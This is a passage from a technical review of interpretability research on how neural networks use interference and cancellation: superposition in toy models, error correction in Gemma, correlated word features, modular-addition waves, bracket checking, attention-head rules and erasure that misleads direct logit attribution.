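$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

The mixing matrix $M$ contains the negated overlaps between the random directions, so adding $Mx$ to the stream would exactly cancel the cross-talk.

With the mixing matrix $M$ set to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. With a random $M$, the error fell as the standard deviation of the entries increased to about 0.03, then rose as it increased further. When a network trained with $M$ continued training without it, the error immediately returned to 0.083. The mixing therefore did more than help training find a good solution that the network could keep without it.

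Bhagat and colleagues also found that the entries of the product of the MLP's output and input matrices correlated strongly with those of the mixing matrix $M$. They didn't fully explain the network, since the weights they constructed from $M$ beat 0.083 but did not match the performance of the trained ones. Still, the evidence is strong that the network's advantage came from overlaps in the residual stream and not from computing all 100 functions in superposition.

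Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, later found that the task does lead to such a solution under a different loss. They removed the residual connection, which made mixing impossible, and averaged the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Higher powers penalize large errors more. Errors of 1 and 0 have nearly the same sum of squares as two errors of 0.7 (1 and 0.98), but about twice the sum of fourth powers (1 and 0.48). Squared error therefore only slightly favors doing everything moderately well, while fourth-power error strongly favors it.

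Under squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under fourth-power error, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 1/28 that of the solution that ignores half of them. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

In the trained network, each input activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output layer uses the set to identify the input. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto another input's set of the same size, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input. Because the sets overlap, every active input also affects the outputs for other inputs. The network reduces this interference by making all its outputs somewhat too small, which makes them less accurate for active inputs but more accurate for the many inactive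 ones.

So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with a suitable loss. Language models normally train on yet another loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, and it isn't clear which of the two solutions this loss would favour. Interference between inputs is still harmful in this network, which works by keeping it low.

### Looking for error correction in language models

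Hänni and colleagues' argument implies that language models need some form of error correction if they compute in superposition over many layers. This correction would have to preserve real features while suppressing the small mixtures of many features that interference produces. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether language models treat real features and these mixtures differently in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

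A small change to an early activation often has almost no effect on later layers, but a larger change in the same direction eventually has a large effect. Their experiment relies on this. In Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, they rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They recorded how far they could rotate it before the stream near the end of the model changed by a set amount. For each direction, they used the median over 30 short texts.

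They then compared single directions with mixtures of two. The candidate features included gender and wealth. They estimated the gender direction by averaging the difference in activations between paired sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If the model reacts only to the overall size of a change, then after adjusting for its sensitivity to each direction, a half-and-half mixture should take effect at the same size as either direction alone. If it responds specifically to gender and to wealth, a mixture has to be larger to take effect, because only part of it lies along each direction.

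An exponent $p$ summarises the comparison. Let $u$ and $v$ be the parts of a change along the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount needed when that direction is used alone. The change takes effect when

$$u^p + v^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, only the overall size matters. If $p$ is larger, mixtures have less effect than single directions of the same adjusted size. The table gives the average exponents and what they imply for an even mixture.

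| Type of direction | Average $p$ | 95% confidence interval | Extra size an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting sentences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | Under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | Under 1% |
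| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | Under 1% |

The differences between random texts are the most useful control. Like the differences between contrasting sentences, they come from real activations, but they don't isolate any concept. The gap between 2.42 and 2.05 therefore suggests that the concept itself has an effect, which is the kind of evidence the content test requires.

The result held in five other models and at different layers, thresholds and text sources, with average exponents between 2.24 and 2.63 for contrasting sentences. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

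An extra 6% isn't much, but measuring along estimated directions may understate the effect. In a toy network built to remove noise from known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but only between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones. If the estimates in Gemma are similarly imperfect, the exponent for its real features could be well above 2.4. However, the toy network differs from a language model in many ways, so its numbers may not carry over.

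There is also a mathematical reason to look for exponents above 2. With $p = 2$, a model's response has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions. Superposition would require the response to single out many more features than that from all their mixtures, which it couldn't do.

Other possible explanations are that models have learned a general robustness unrelated to interference, or that they pull unusual activations back towards the region where normal ones lie. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that layers in several models draw altered activations back towards regions typical of natural text. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.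 They did not test whether removing the suspected correction makes the model worse.

### When features occur together

The work covered so far in this section treats interference as a problem that a network must tolerate or remove. This view follows almost inevitably from the usual toy data, in which features are independent. The presence of one feature then gives no information about another, so any effect it has on the value read for the other can only be noise. Real features aren't independent; for example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

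In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features. The networks stored these features in perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, the networks placed the features close together, so that they interfered positively, and with even less, merged them into a single direction. Prieto and colleagues later studied the effect of the much richer correlations in real text.

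The vocabulary consisted of the 10,000 most frequent words, other than common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared, but not their order or frequency. The training data contained about 1.6 million such lists. The network was the same kind of autoencoder as in "Toy Models of Superposition", so the researchers knew exactly what the features were.

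For word $i$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

As before, the first term is the signal and the sum, $I_i$, is the interference. If a word's direction has a squared length of 0.5, the signal provides only half the value needed for a perfect reconstruction, and the other half has to come from elsewhere.

Suppose that "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appeared together, and that the network had one dimension for both. It could give each word a weight of about 0.71, whose square is 0.5. When the names appear, each word's reading gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from interference by the other, which add up to the correct value of 1. When neither appears, both readings are 0.

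The same thing happens with more words if they vary together in a simple enough way. Leave out the ReLU and the bias for a moment, and let $\varepsilon_i = f_i - \hat{f}_i$ be the reconstruction error. Rearranging the equation gives

$$I_i = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, f_i - \varepsilon_i$$

The covariance of the data describes how the words vary together, and its rank is the number of independent patterns needed to account for all that variation. If the rank is no larger than the number of dimensions $m$, the network can store every pattern and reconstruct the data perfectly. The interference is then a fixed fraction of the signal. It supplies the missing part of a word's reading when the word is present and sums to zero when the word is absent.

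Real text only comes close to this. If "Lennon" appears without "McCartney", both readings in the example are 0.5, although the reading for "McCartney" should be 0. A bias of −0.5 with a ReLU would remove the false reading, but it would also lower both correct readings from 1 to 0.5 when the names appear together. Networks trained on real text have to compromise between using interference and filtering it out.

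Weight decay favours using interference over filtering it out, because using it takes smaller weights. To filter interference and still recover each feature at full strength, a network needs a direction with a squared length of about 1 for each feature, so the squared weights for $d$ features add up to about $d$. A linear network that stores $m$ shared patterns needs a total of only $m$. In the two-name example, the totals are 2 and 1. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, they are about 10,000 and 1,000, although the linear network reconstructs only what its 1,000 patterns capture.

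Prieto and colleagues first looked for both solutions in a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, like months, so that neighbours were often active together. They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, both kinds of network learned much the same circular arrangement, which reflected the correlations. From six dimensions on, which is the number needed to fit 12 features as six antipodal pairs, the network with a ReLU learned such pairs instead, while the linear one kept the circular arrangement. As the number of dimensions approached 12, each feature got its own dimension and the overlap disappeared.

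The real months behave similarly. In Wikipedia text, January appears more often with December and February than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the month directions form a circle in calendar order when projected onto the two dimensions in which they vary most. Researchers had found similar circles in language models, and some saw them as a challenge to the idea that features are one-dimensional. In this autoencoder, the circle comes from twelve separate word features whose overlaps follow the calendar. No two month directions are perpendicular, but a linear readout still accounts for 98% of the variance in the month features.

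"Christmas" points towards "December" on the circle of months. When "Christmas" is the only input word, the network reconstructs it with a value of just 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages, "December" and other related words raise this value, and interference makes the reconstruction of "Christmas" more accurate in 81% of the validation examples that contain it. Months on opposite sides of the circle push the value in opposite directions. If all twelve appear, as they might in a table of dates, their contributions nearly cancel and the network doesn't produce a false positive for "Christmas". The ReLU and negative bias help suppress false positives in other passages.

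Recovering rarer words depends more on context. The network can barely recover "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when each appears alone, but in real passages it accounts for more than half of their variance. Interference from words such as "barometric" helped the network recover "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation example that contained "mbar".

These comparisons come close to the narrow removal experiment described earlier. They keep a word's own contribution but remove what the other words add to its reading, and the reconstruction usually gets worse. This is much better evidence than the shape of the directions. Prieto and colleagues point out that a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, also develops a circle, even though its training data contain no such correlations. That circle comes from the sine and cosine values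 the network computes with.

Words do not all benefit from overlap in the same way. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout worked well enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU. As the number of dimensions increased, the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered structure. Clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but training with weight decay brought them back at 800.

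A word's position can be meaningful even when the network reconstructs the word poorly. Poorly reconstructed words still formed sensible clusters, with medical terms in one place and astronomical terms in another. The network seems to have learned what kind of passage these words appear in before it had room to identify them individually.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103 and found similar clusters and a circle of months. But they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, not to predict the next one, so its task was again to remember its input. A language model has to produce something its input doesn't contain. The bag-of-words networks show that training can arrange stored features so that they help recover each other, but not that a language model's layers use such overlaps to predict the next word.

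## Small networks that compute by adding and cancelling

In modular addition, counting starts again from 0 whenever a total reaches some number $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. A network that does modular addition has to produce something its input doesn't contain, unlike the autoencoders in the last section. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and their weights are regular enough that researchers have worked out how they do it.

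### Adding numbers with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$. The input was two numbers and an equals sign, and training covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it start to get the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking. The finished network works in three steps:

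1. The embedding represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of $2\pi ka/p$ for a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies. For each frequency, this places the numbers around a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of $2\pi k(a+b)/p$, which give the position of the sum on the same circle.
3. The unembedding row for each possible answer $c$ contains the cosine and sine of $2\pi kc/p$. Its dot product with the final vector is a sum of waves:

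$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k A_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Here $A_k$ is the size of each wave. Every wave reaches its peak at the right answer. At a wrong answer, some waves are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. These are the values for 3 + 5 with $p = 7$ and waves of size 1:

| Answer $c$ | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
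| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Wave 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, with a lead of only 0.38. All three waves together give it a lead of 3.5. Tripling wave 1 would increase the lead to only 1.13, so most of the improvement comes from cancellation.

With $p = 113$, a single wave gives the right answer a lead of 0.0015. To give that answer a high probability, a network would have to scale the wave up by a factor of several thousand, which weight decay penalizes. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five waves have size 1, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

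In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found networks that use one frequency only rarely, at the edge of the training settings they tried. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good lead grows only with the logarithm of $p$. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.4 at $p = 113$ at least half the time. A network can therefore do modular addition without cancelling waves, but it relies on cancellation to do so with a good lead.

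The cancellation happens when the unembedding converts the final vector into logits. Nanda and colleagues found that the logits depend almost entirely on the MLP's output, and very little on what was in the residual stream before it. The waves are therefore all part of one MLP output, and they don't need overlapping directions. The directions for the 113 answers must overlap, because five frequencies provide only ten dimensions. In the example with $p = 7$, three waves provide six dimensions for seven answers, and the directions of any two answers have a cosine of −1/6.

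This case passes all four tests. The network hardly uses the key frequencies while it memorises during the first 1,400 training passes, then comes to rely on them. The peak moves with the input and picks out one answer. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten key directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 from random guessing.

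Removing a wave eliminates both what it adds to the right answer's score and what it cancels at the wrong answers. In the example with $p = 7$, removing wave 3 lowers the right answer's score from 3 to 2 and raises the scores of the wrong answers 0 and 2 from −0.5 to 0.4. The right answer's lead falls from 3.5 to 1.6, and slightly less than half of that drop comes from the higher scores of the wrong answers.

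The result holds for more than one way of training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules. Under one rule, the network depended on its leading frequencies just as the standard network did, but spread this dependence over more frequencies.

### How neurons make the waves

A network has to multiply cosines to get from the positions of $a$ and $b$ to the position of their sum, but a neuron can only add its inputs and apply a simple function. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how neurons can do this multiplication collectively. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons and no residual stream, using $p = 23$. Each neuron's input weights for both numbers followed a cosine wave with a single frequency $k$ and phase $\phi$ (how far the wave is shifted). Its output weights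 for the possible answers followed a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

The mathematics is simplest if the neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. With $\theta_n = 2\pi kn/p$, its contribution to answer $c$ is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\theta_{a-b}}{2}\right)\Big[\cos\theta_{a+b-c} + 2\cos(\theta_c + 2\phi) + \cos(\theta_{a+b+c} + 4\phi)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the useful wave. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, so neurons with different phases can cancel them. For example, four neurons could have phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Doubling the phases gives 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and four cosines spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. Multiplying the phases by four gives two waves at 0° and two at 180°, which also add up to zero, so only the useful wave is left.

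In He and colleagues' network, the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle. Training may not have to arrange this very precisely, because *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases also gets the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Random phases in a wide network are already nearly even, so the even spread is weak evidence of learning. The doubled phase on the output side is better evidence, because the useful wave would not line up without it.

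The ReLU in the real network relies on another cancellation. The ReLU of $x$ equals half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$. Across neurons with evenly spread phases, the $x$ parts cancel and the absolute values produce the answer. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with an absolute value or a square, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with $x$ or $x^3$ it fell to about 4%, no better than chance with 23 possible answers.

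*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that very small networks don't always organise themselves this way, since a network with one neuron may not settle on a single frequency.

The squared cosine in front of the brackets has no phase in it, so spreading the phases can't remove it. This factor comes from adding the positions of $a$ and $b$ on a circle. If the positions are nearly opposite, they almost cancel, and that frequency contributes almost nothing. McCracken and colleagues describe two kinds of transformer that do modular addition. "Clock" networks add the angles, while "pizza" networks average the positions and so have this weakness.

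For 3 + 5 with $p = 7$, the squared cosine reduces wave 1 to 0.39 of its size, wave 2 to 0.05 and wave 3 to 0.81, so the right answer scores 1.25 instead of 3. Wave 2 nearly disappears because 3 and 5 are almost opposite on its circle. The answers 6 and 3, which are twice each input modulo 7, score 0.375, and the others score −0.5. He et al. prove that if all frequencies contribute equally, these two false peaks always rise half as far above the other answers as the right one does.

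Cancellation therefore both helps and hurts the same network. Waves that cancel at the wrong answers make the right one stand out. But when two positions on a circle cancel, information is lost, and the network needs other frequencies to make up for it.

### When cancellation depends on the description

Transformers that multiply modulo a prime $p$ seemed to need every frequency, while those that add need only a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that this was because researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number modulo $p$ except 0 is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers is the same as adding their exponents. With $p = 7$ and base 3, the powers starting from $3^0$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying 2 by 6 gives $3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$, which is 5.

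Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply with $p = 113$ and analysed it with the numbers in both orders:

| | Usual order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen found this mechanism for about 80% of random starting points. In the usual order, the representation looks like a sum of dozens of waves that mostly cancel, but no part of the network produces those waves separately, so the cancellation is only a result of the description. The four waves in the other order also cancel at wrong answers, but separate groups of neurons produce them. It makes sense to call this cancellation real because one could remove a single wave and leave the rest.

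### Recognising pairs of names

A network can also use cancellation to check whether two things match. Suppose it has to accept the names of eight famous athletes, such as "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning", and reject mixtures such as "Peyton Ruth". Each first name and each last name has its own input.

Researchers first built a six-neuron network by hand to recognize athletes from their first and last names. Each neuron has a list of four athletes and activates if the first name and the last name each belong to someone on its list. Each athlete is on three lists. Babe Ruth is on lists 1, 2 and 3, and Peyton Manning is on lists 1, 3 and 5. "Peyton Manning" therefore activates three neurons, and "Peyton Ruth" activates two, neurons 1 and 3. This is computation in superposition, and partial matches like "Peyton Ruth" are errors that a threshold of 2.5 removes. The method needs only 12 neurons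 for 64 athletes.

When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, only some of its neurons worked this way. Others came in pairs that used subtraction. Each first name adds a number to the neuron's input, and the matching last name subtracts the same number. If Babe, Peyton and Michael add 1, 2 and 3, then Ruth, Manning and Jordan subtract 1, 2 and 3:

| Name | Total $s$ | ReLU($s$) | ReLU($-s$) | Famous? |
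|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Peyton Manning | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Babe Jordan | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | 2 | No |

Matching names cancel exactly. The network needs two neurons because one ReLU would miss mismatches with a negative total. It accepts a name only when neither neuron is active.

The researchers then built a network from just these two neurons. In principle it can recognise any number of pairs, as long as no first or last name belongs to more than one athlete, but it needs more precision as the number of pairs grows. With 1,000 pairs and numbers between −1 and 1, the closest two numbers are at most about 0.002 apart, so some mismatches give a total very close to 0. The two-neuron network also loses information that the six-neuron one keeps. Every famous name gives a total of 0, so a later layer could detect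 that a name is famous but not identify the athlete.

Training can also find the two-neuron solution. It did so reliably when the neurons were leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and the starting values were negative. Otherwise it needed help, such as the random variation from training on small batches. When the researchers added noise of about 10% to the weights, the network made mistakes, but further training restored its perfect score.

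The cancellation depends on the input and on which names match. For the three athletes above, the removal test replaces every last name's number with the average of −2. The network then accepts Peyton with any last name and rejects Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan.

Changing the basis wouldn't remove this cancellation. The names start on separate inputs and don't overlap. They cancel only when a neuron reads both, and checking whether two numbers are equal means subtracting one from the other, whatever the coordinates.

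### Checking brackets

Subtraction also seems a natural way to check whether brackets balance, meaning that each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string. Researchers studied a three-layer transformer that checks strings of up to 40 brackets and gets 99.99% of random strings right. Each position in it can attend to both earlier and later positions.

One attention head in the first layer spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and everything after it. From each opening bracket it copies nearly the same vector, and from each closing bracket a vector that points almost exactly the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.995. If the two vectors are $v$ and $-v$ and a share $q$ of the brackets are opening ones, the head writes

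$$q\,v - (1-q)\,v = (2q-1)\,v$$

For the string "(()", two of the three brackets are opening ones, so the head writes a third of $v$. This isn't zero, so the string can't be balanced. A total of zero isn't enough, though, because ")(" also has one bracket of each kind. The network has to check the order too, and it can do so with the same averages, taken from each position to the end of the string:

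| String | Last bracket | Last two | Last three | All four | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(()" | −1 | 0 | 0.33 | | No: the total isn't 0 |
| "(())" | −1 | −1 | −0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| "())(" | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | No: one value is above 0 |

A value above zero means some opening bracket has no matching closing bracket after it. The researchers concluded that the first two MLPs turn these averages into yes-or-no answers. A head in the last layer then detects a failure at any position, while two other heads pass on whether the total is zero and whether the first bracket is an opening one.

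To test this explanation, the researchers replaced activations with those from other strings that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. They scored the results from 0%, for shuffled outputs, to 100%, for the intact network. A broad version of the explanation scored 93%. A more specific version, in which the result for the total depends on the averaging head, scored 88%. The score was still 84% when the averaging head's output on this path came from a random string, so the head made only a small difference there.

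The full explanation's score of 72% overstates how good it is. The altered network had a loss of 1.22, while a model could get 0.57 by giving every string a 26% probability of being balanced, which is the fraction that are. The altered network still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so much of its high loss came from overconfident mistakes. The measurements clearly show the opposite vectors, but the evidence for how the network uses them is only moderate.

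The network also doesn't need opposite vectors. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so if it copies $o$ from opening brackets and $c$ from closing ones, it writes

$$q\,o + (1-q)\,c = \tfrac{1}{2}(o+c) + \left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(o-c)$$

The first part is constant, so a later neuron's bias can remove it. Suppose $o = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. A string with equal numbers of the two brackets gives (0.5, 0.5), and "(()" gives (0.67, 0.33). A neuron that subtracts the second number from the first gets 0 and 0.33, as before. The two kinds of bracket must have opposite effects on some later readout, but they don't have to cancel in the residual stream.

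*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer that checks whether brackets nested at most two deep are balanced, without comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. It marks each opening bracket that comes right before a closing one, along with that closing bracket, then ignores the marked brackets and repeats the step once. The string is balanced if every bracket ends up marked.

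### Rules that no single attention head contains

The information an attention head copies depends on the token it attends to, not on the token that is attending. This makes it hard for one head to follow a rule that involves both, such as "after token $k$, predict $f(k)$, but only if token 0 appeared earlier". When the head attends to token 0, it can't copy $f(k)$, because token 0 provides the same information whatever $k$ is.

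Researchers at Anthropic trained small networks on rules like this and first thought that the heads were storing more rules than they had room for, which they called attention head superposition. They later found a simpler explanation that needs only two heads. The first attends to the current token and raises the logit of $f(k)$. The second does the opposite, unless token 0 is present. In that case its attention goes to token 0, and it writes nothing that affects $f(k)$:

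| Token 0 earlier in the text? | First head | Second head | Logit of $f(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| No | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This has the same structure as the earlier quotation example, and cancellation provides the "only if" part of the rule. Replacing the second head's output with its average would make the network treat both rows alike. But the same two heads work for every token $k$, so the network needs interference without needing superposition to fit many rules into too few heads. A network with an MLP could also combine the two conditions in a neuron.

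A later experiment looked for superposition in attention heads using a different task. The text contained two signal tokens, each numbered from 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens. The network had to identify the pair, ignoring order, so there were ten possible answers. It had one layer with two heads and no MLP.

Each head learned to attend to one signal token according to a fixed order of priority. One head preferred 2, then 3, 4 and 1, while the other preferred 1, then 4, 3 and 2. If the text contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3. Since it would have attended to 2 if there had been one, it could rule out pairs with a 2. The second head attended to 4 and could rule out pairs with a 1:

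| Head | Attends to | Answers it raises |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 and 3; 3 and 3; 3 and 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 and 4; 3 and 4; 4 and 4 |

Only "3 and 4" gets support from both heads. Either head alone would leave three possible answers, so the network has to add their outputs to single one out.

Another researcher objected that one head could do the whole task. The head would attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token would add 2 to every pair that contains it once and 3 to the pair that contains it twice. With 3 and 4 in the text, "3 and 4" would receive an average of 2, "3 and 3" and "4 and 4" would receive 1.5, and every other pair would receive at most 1. The head needs only four dimensions, enough to tell the four signal tokens apart.

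The researcher who ran the experiment agreed that this was simpler. But networks with two heads of at least four dimensions each still learned to divide the work, and networks with two one-dimensional heads also solved the task perfectly. In both solutions, evidence from the two tokens adds up at the right answer. The task requires this addition, but splitting it between two heads is only one way to do it and doesn't show that the heads are in superposition.

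### Cancellation in image classifiers

Shu (2026) makes a similar claim about image classifiers, though not about the residual stream, in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*. The paper studies convolutional networks, which process an image through many channels and then score each class by adding up the channels with positive and negative weights. Shu turned each channel's response back into an image and found that most of these images showed much the same scene. The positive and negative parts of a class score each contained both the object and the background, but their sum mostly contained the object.

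Suppose one channel contains 3 units of bird and 5 of background, and another contains 1 unit of bird and 5 of background. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2 units of bird and no background. In Shu's measurements, one shared pattern accounted for 77% of the energy across channels in one combination of network and dataset and 96% in another. Subtracting the average channel greatly reduced these figures. So, as with the brackets, part of what cancels is a common offset, and its apparent size depends on where zero is set.

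Shu also removed channels and found that those focused on one part of a cat mattered more for recognising its breed. This shows that the channels affect the classification, but it doesn't test whether cancelling the background does. The reconstructed images also depend on correction steps that Shu trained to make them resemble the input, so some of the shared scene could come from the method. When Shu tried the same analysis on a vision transformer, which does have a residual stream, the sum was no more focused on the object than the positive and negative parts.

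## Components that erase or suppress what others wrote

Some components of language models also counteract what others write to the residual stream, but it is harder to find out why. Each small network in the last section had one task, so the only question was whether cancellation helped with that task. An attention head in a language model affects predictions on every kind of text, and it can make the right answer less likely in one task while improving predictions overall.

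A component can counteract earlier ones by erasure or suppression. In erasure, it removes a vector that an earlier component wrote. In suppression, it lowers one answer's score, which other components raised, and leaves the rest of what they wrote in place. A component can also change the model's answer without counteracting earlier ones, by adding evidence for a different answer.

For example, suppose the only possible answers are "love" and "war" and the stream has two dimensions, which the model reads as their two logits. An earlier head has written (2, 1):

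| What a later component does | Its write | Logit of "love" | Logit of "war" | Lead of "war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Erases the earlier write | (−2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses "love" | (−2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds evidence for "war" | (0, 2) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With only two possible answers, as here, suppressing "love" gives the same probabilities as adding evidence for "war", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With more answers, the effects differ because suppressing "love" raises the probability of every other answer by the same factor.

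### Adding independent evidence

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b recalls facts. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country of" and raise many countries, whichever building the prompt names. Both groups raise "Italy". Some heads do both, and the MLPs also raise many countries.

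The heads that read the subject often do so regardless of the question. If the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". This does little harm as long as the heads that read "country of" don't raise it too.

This is constructive interference on the right answer, but no component has to respond to what another wrote.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

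Chughtai and colleagues measured these contributions with direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into one share per component, as in the earlier "Paris" example.

A component with a large share did not necessarily help to choose the answer. If a later component erases its write, both have large shares of opposite sign, and possibly neither affected the answer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked each component's write with the projection ratio

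$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

where $b$ is the write and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the write is still there in full, and 0 means that nothing is left of it along its own direction. If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream later contains (0.5, 8), the ratio is 0.25.

The researchers numbered layers and heads from 0. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) had a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads in layer 2 had written, the median ratio over 300 samples of training text was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 91% of what it had written.

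To check whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from the input that determines what the heads copy, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the heads cancel L0H2's output because they read it. The ratio still fell in later layers, which suggests that other components erase it too.

Direct logit attribution assigned L0H2 large contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. The part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2 had contributions of the opposite sign, which offset about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

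One test prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 favoured "bottom" over "top". But it favoured "bottom" just as much when the researchers gave it unrelated text as input, so this effect didn't depend on the sentence about the cupboard. The same happened on three other prompts built around words that L0H2's output favours. As expected, the large contributions of other heads on these prompts changed greatly with unrelated text.

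L0H2's effect on these predictions hardly changes with the text, so at least part of what the later heads erase is close to a constant, much like the thought experiment in which one layer always adds 100 and another always adds −97. This also makes it less likely that the erasure computes anything.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components erase old vectors to make room for new ones. The GELU-4L results fit this idea, but they don't show that later layers use the freed space or that the erasure improves the model's predictions.

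### Overshadowing instead of cancelling

A model may not need to erase old vectors if it can write new ones that are larger. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) reports that the residual stream in GPT2-XL grows in length by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, the stream becomes almost five times as long, so a vector that stays the same size ends up with about a fifth of its original share of the stream.

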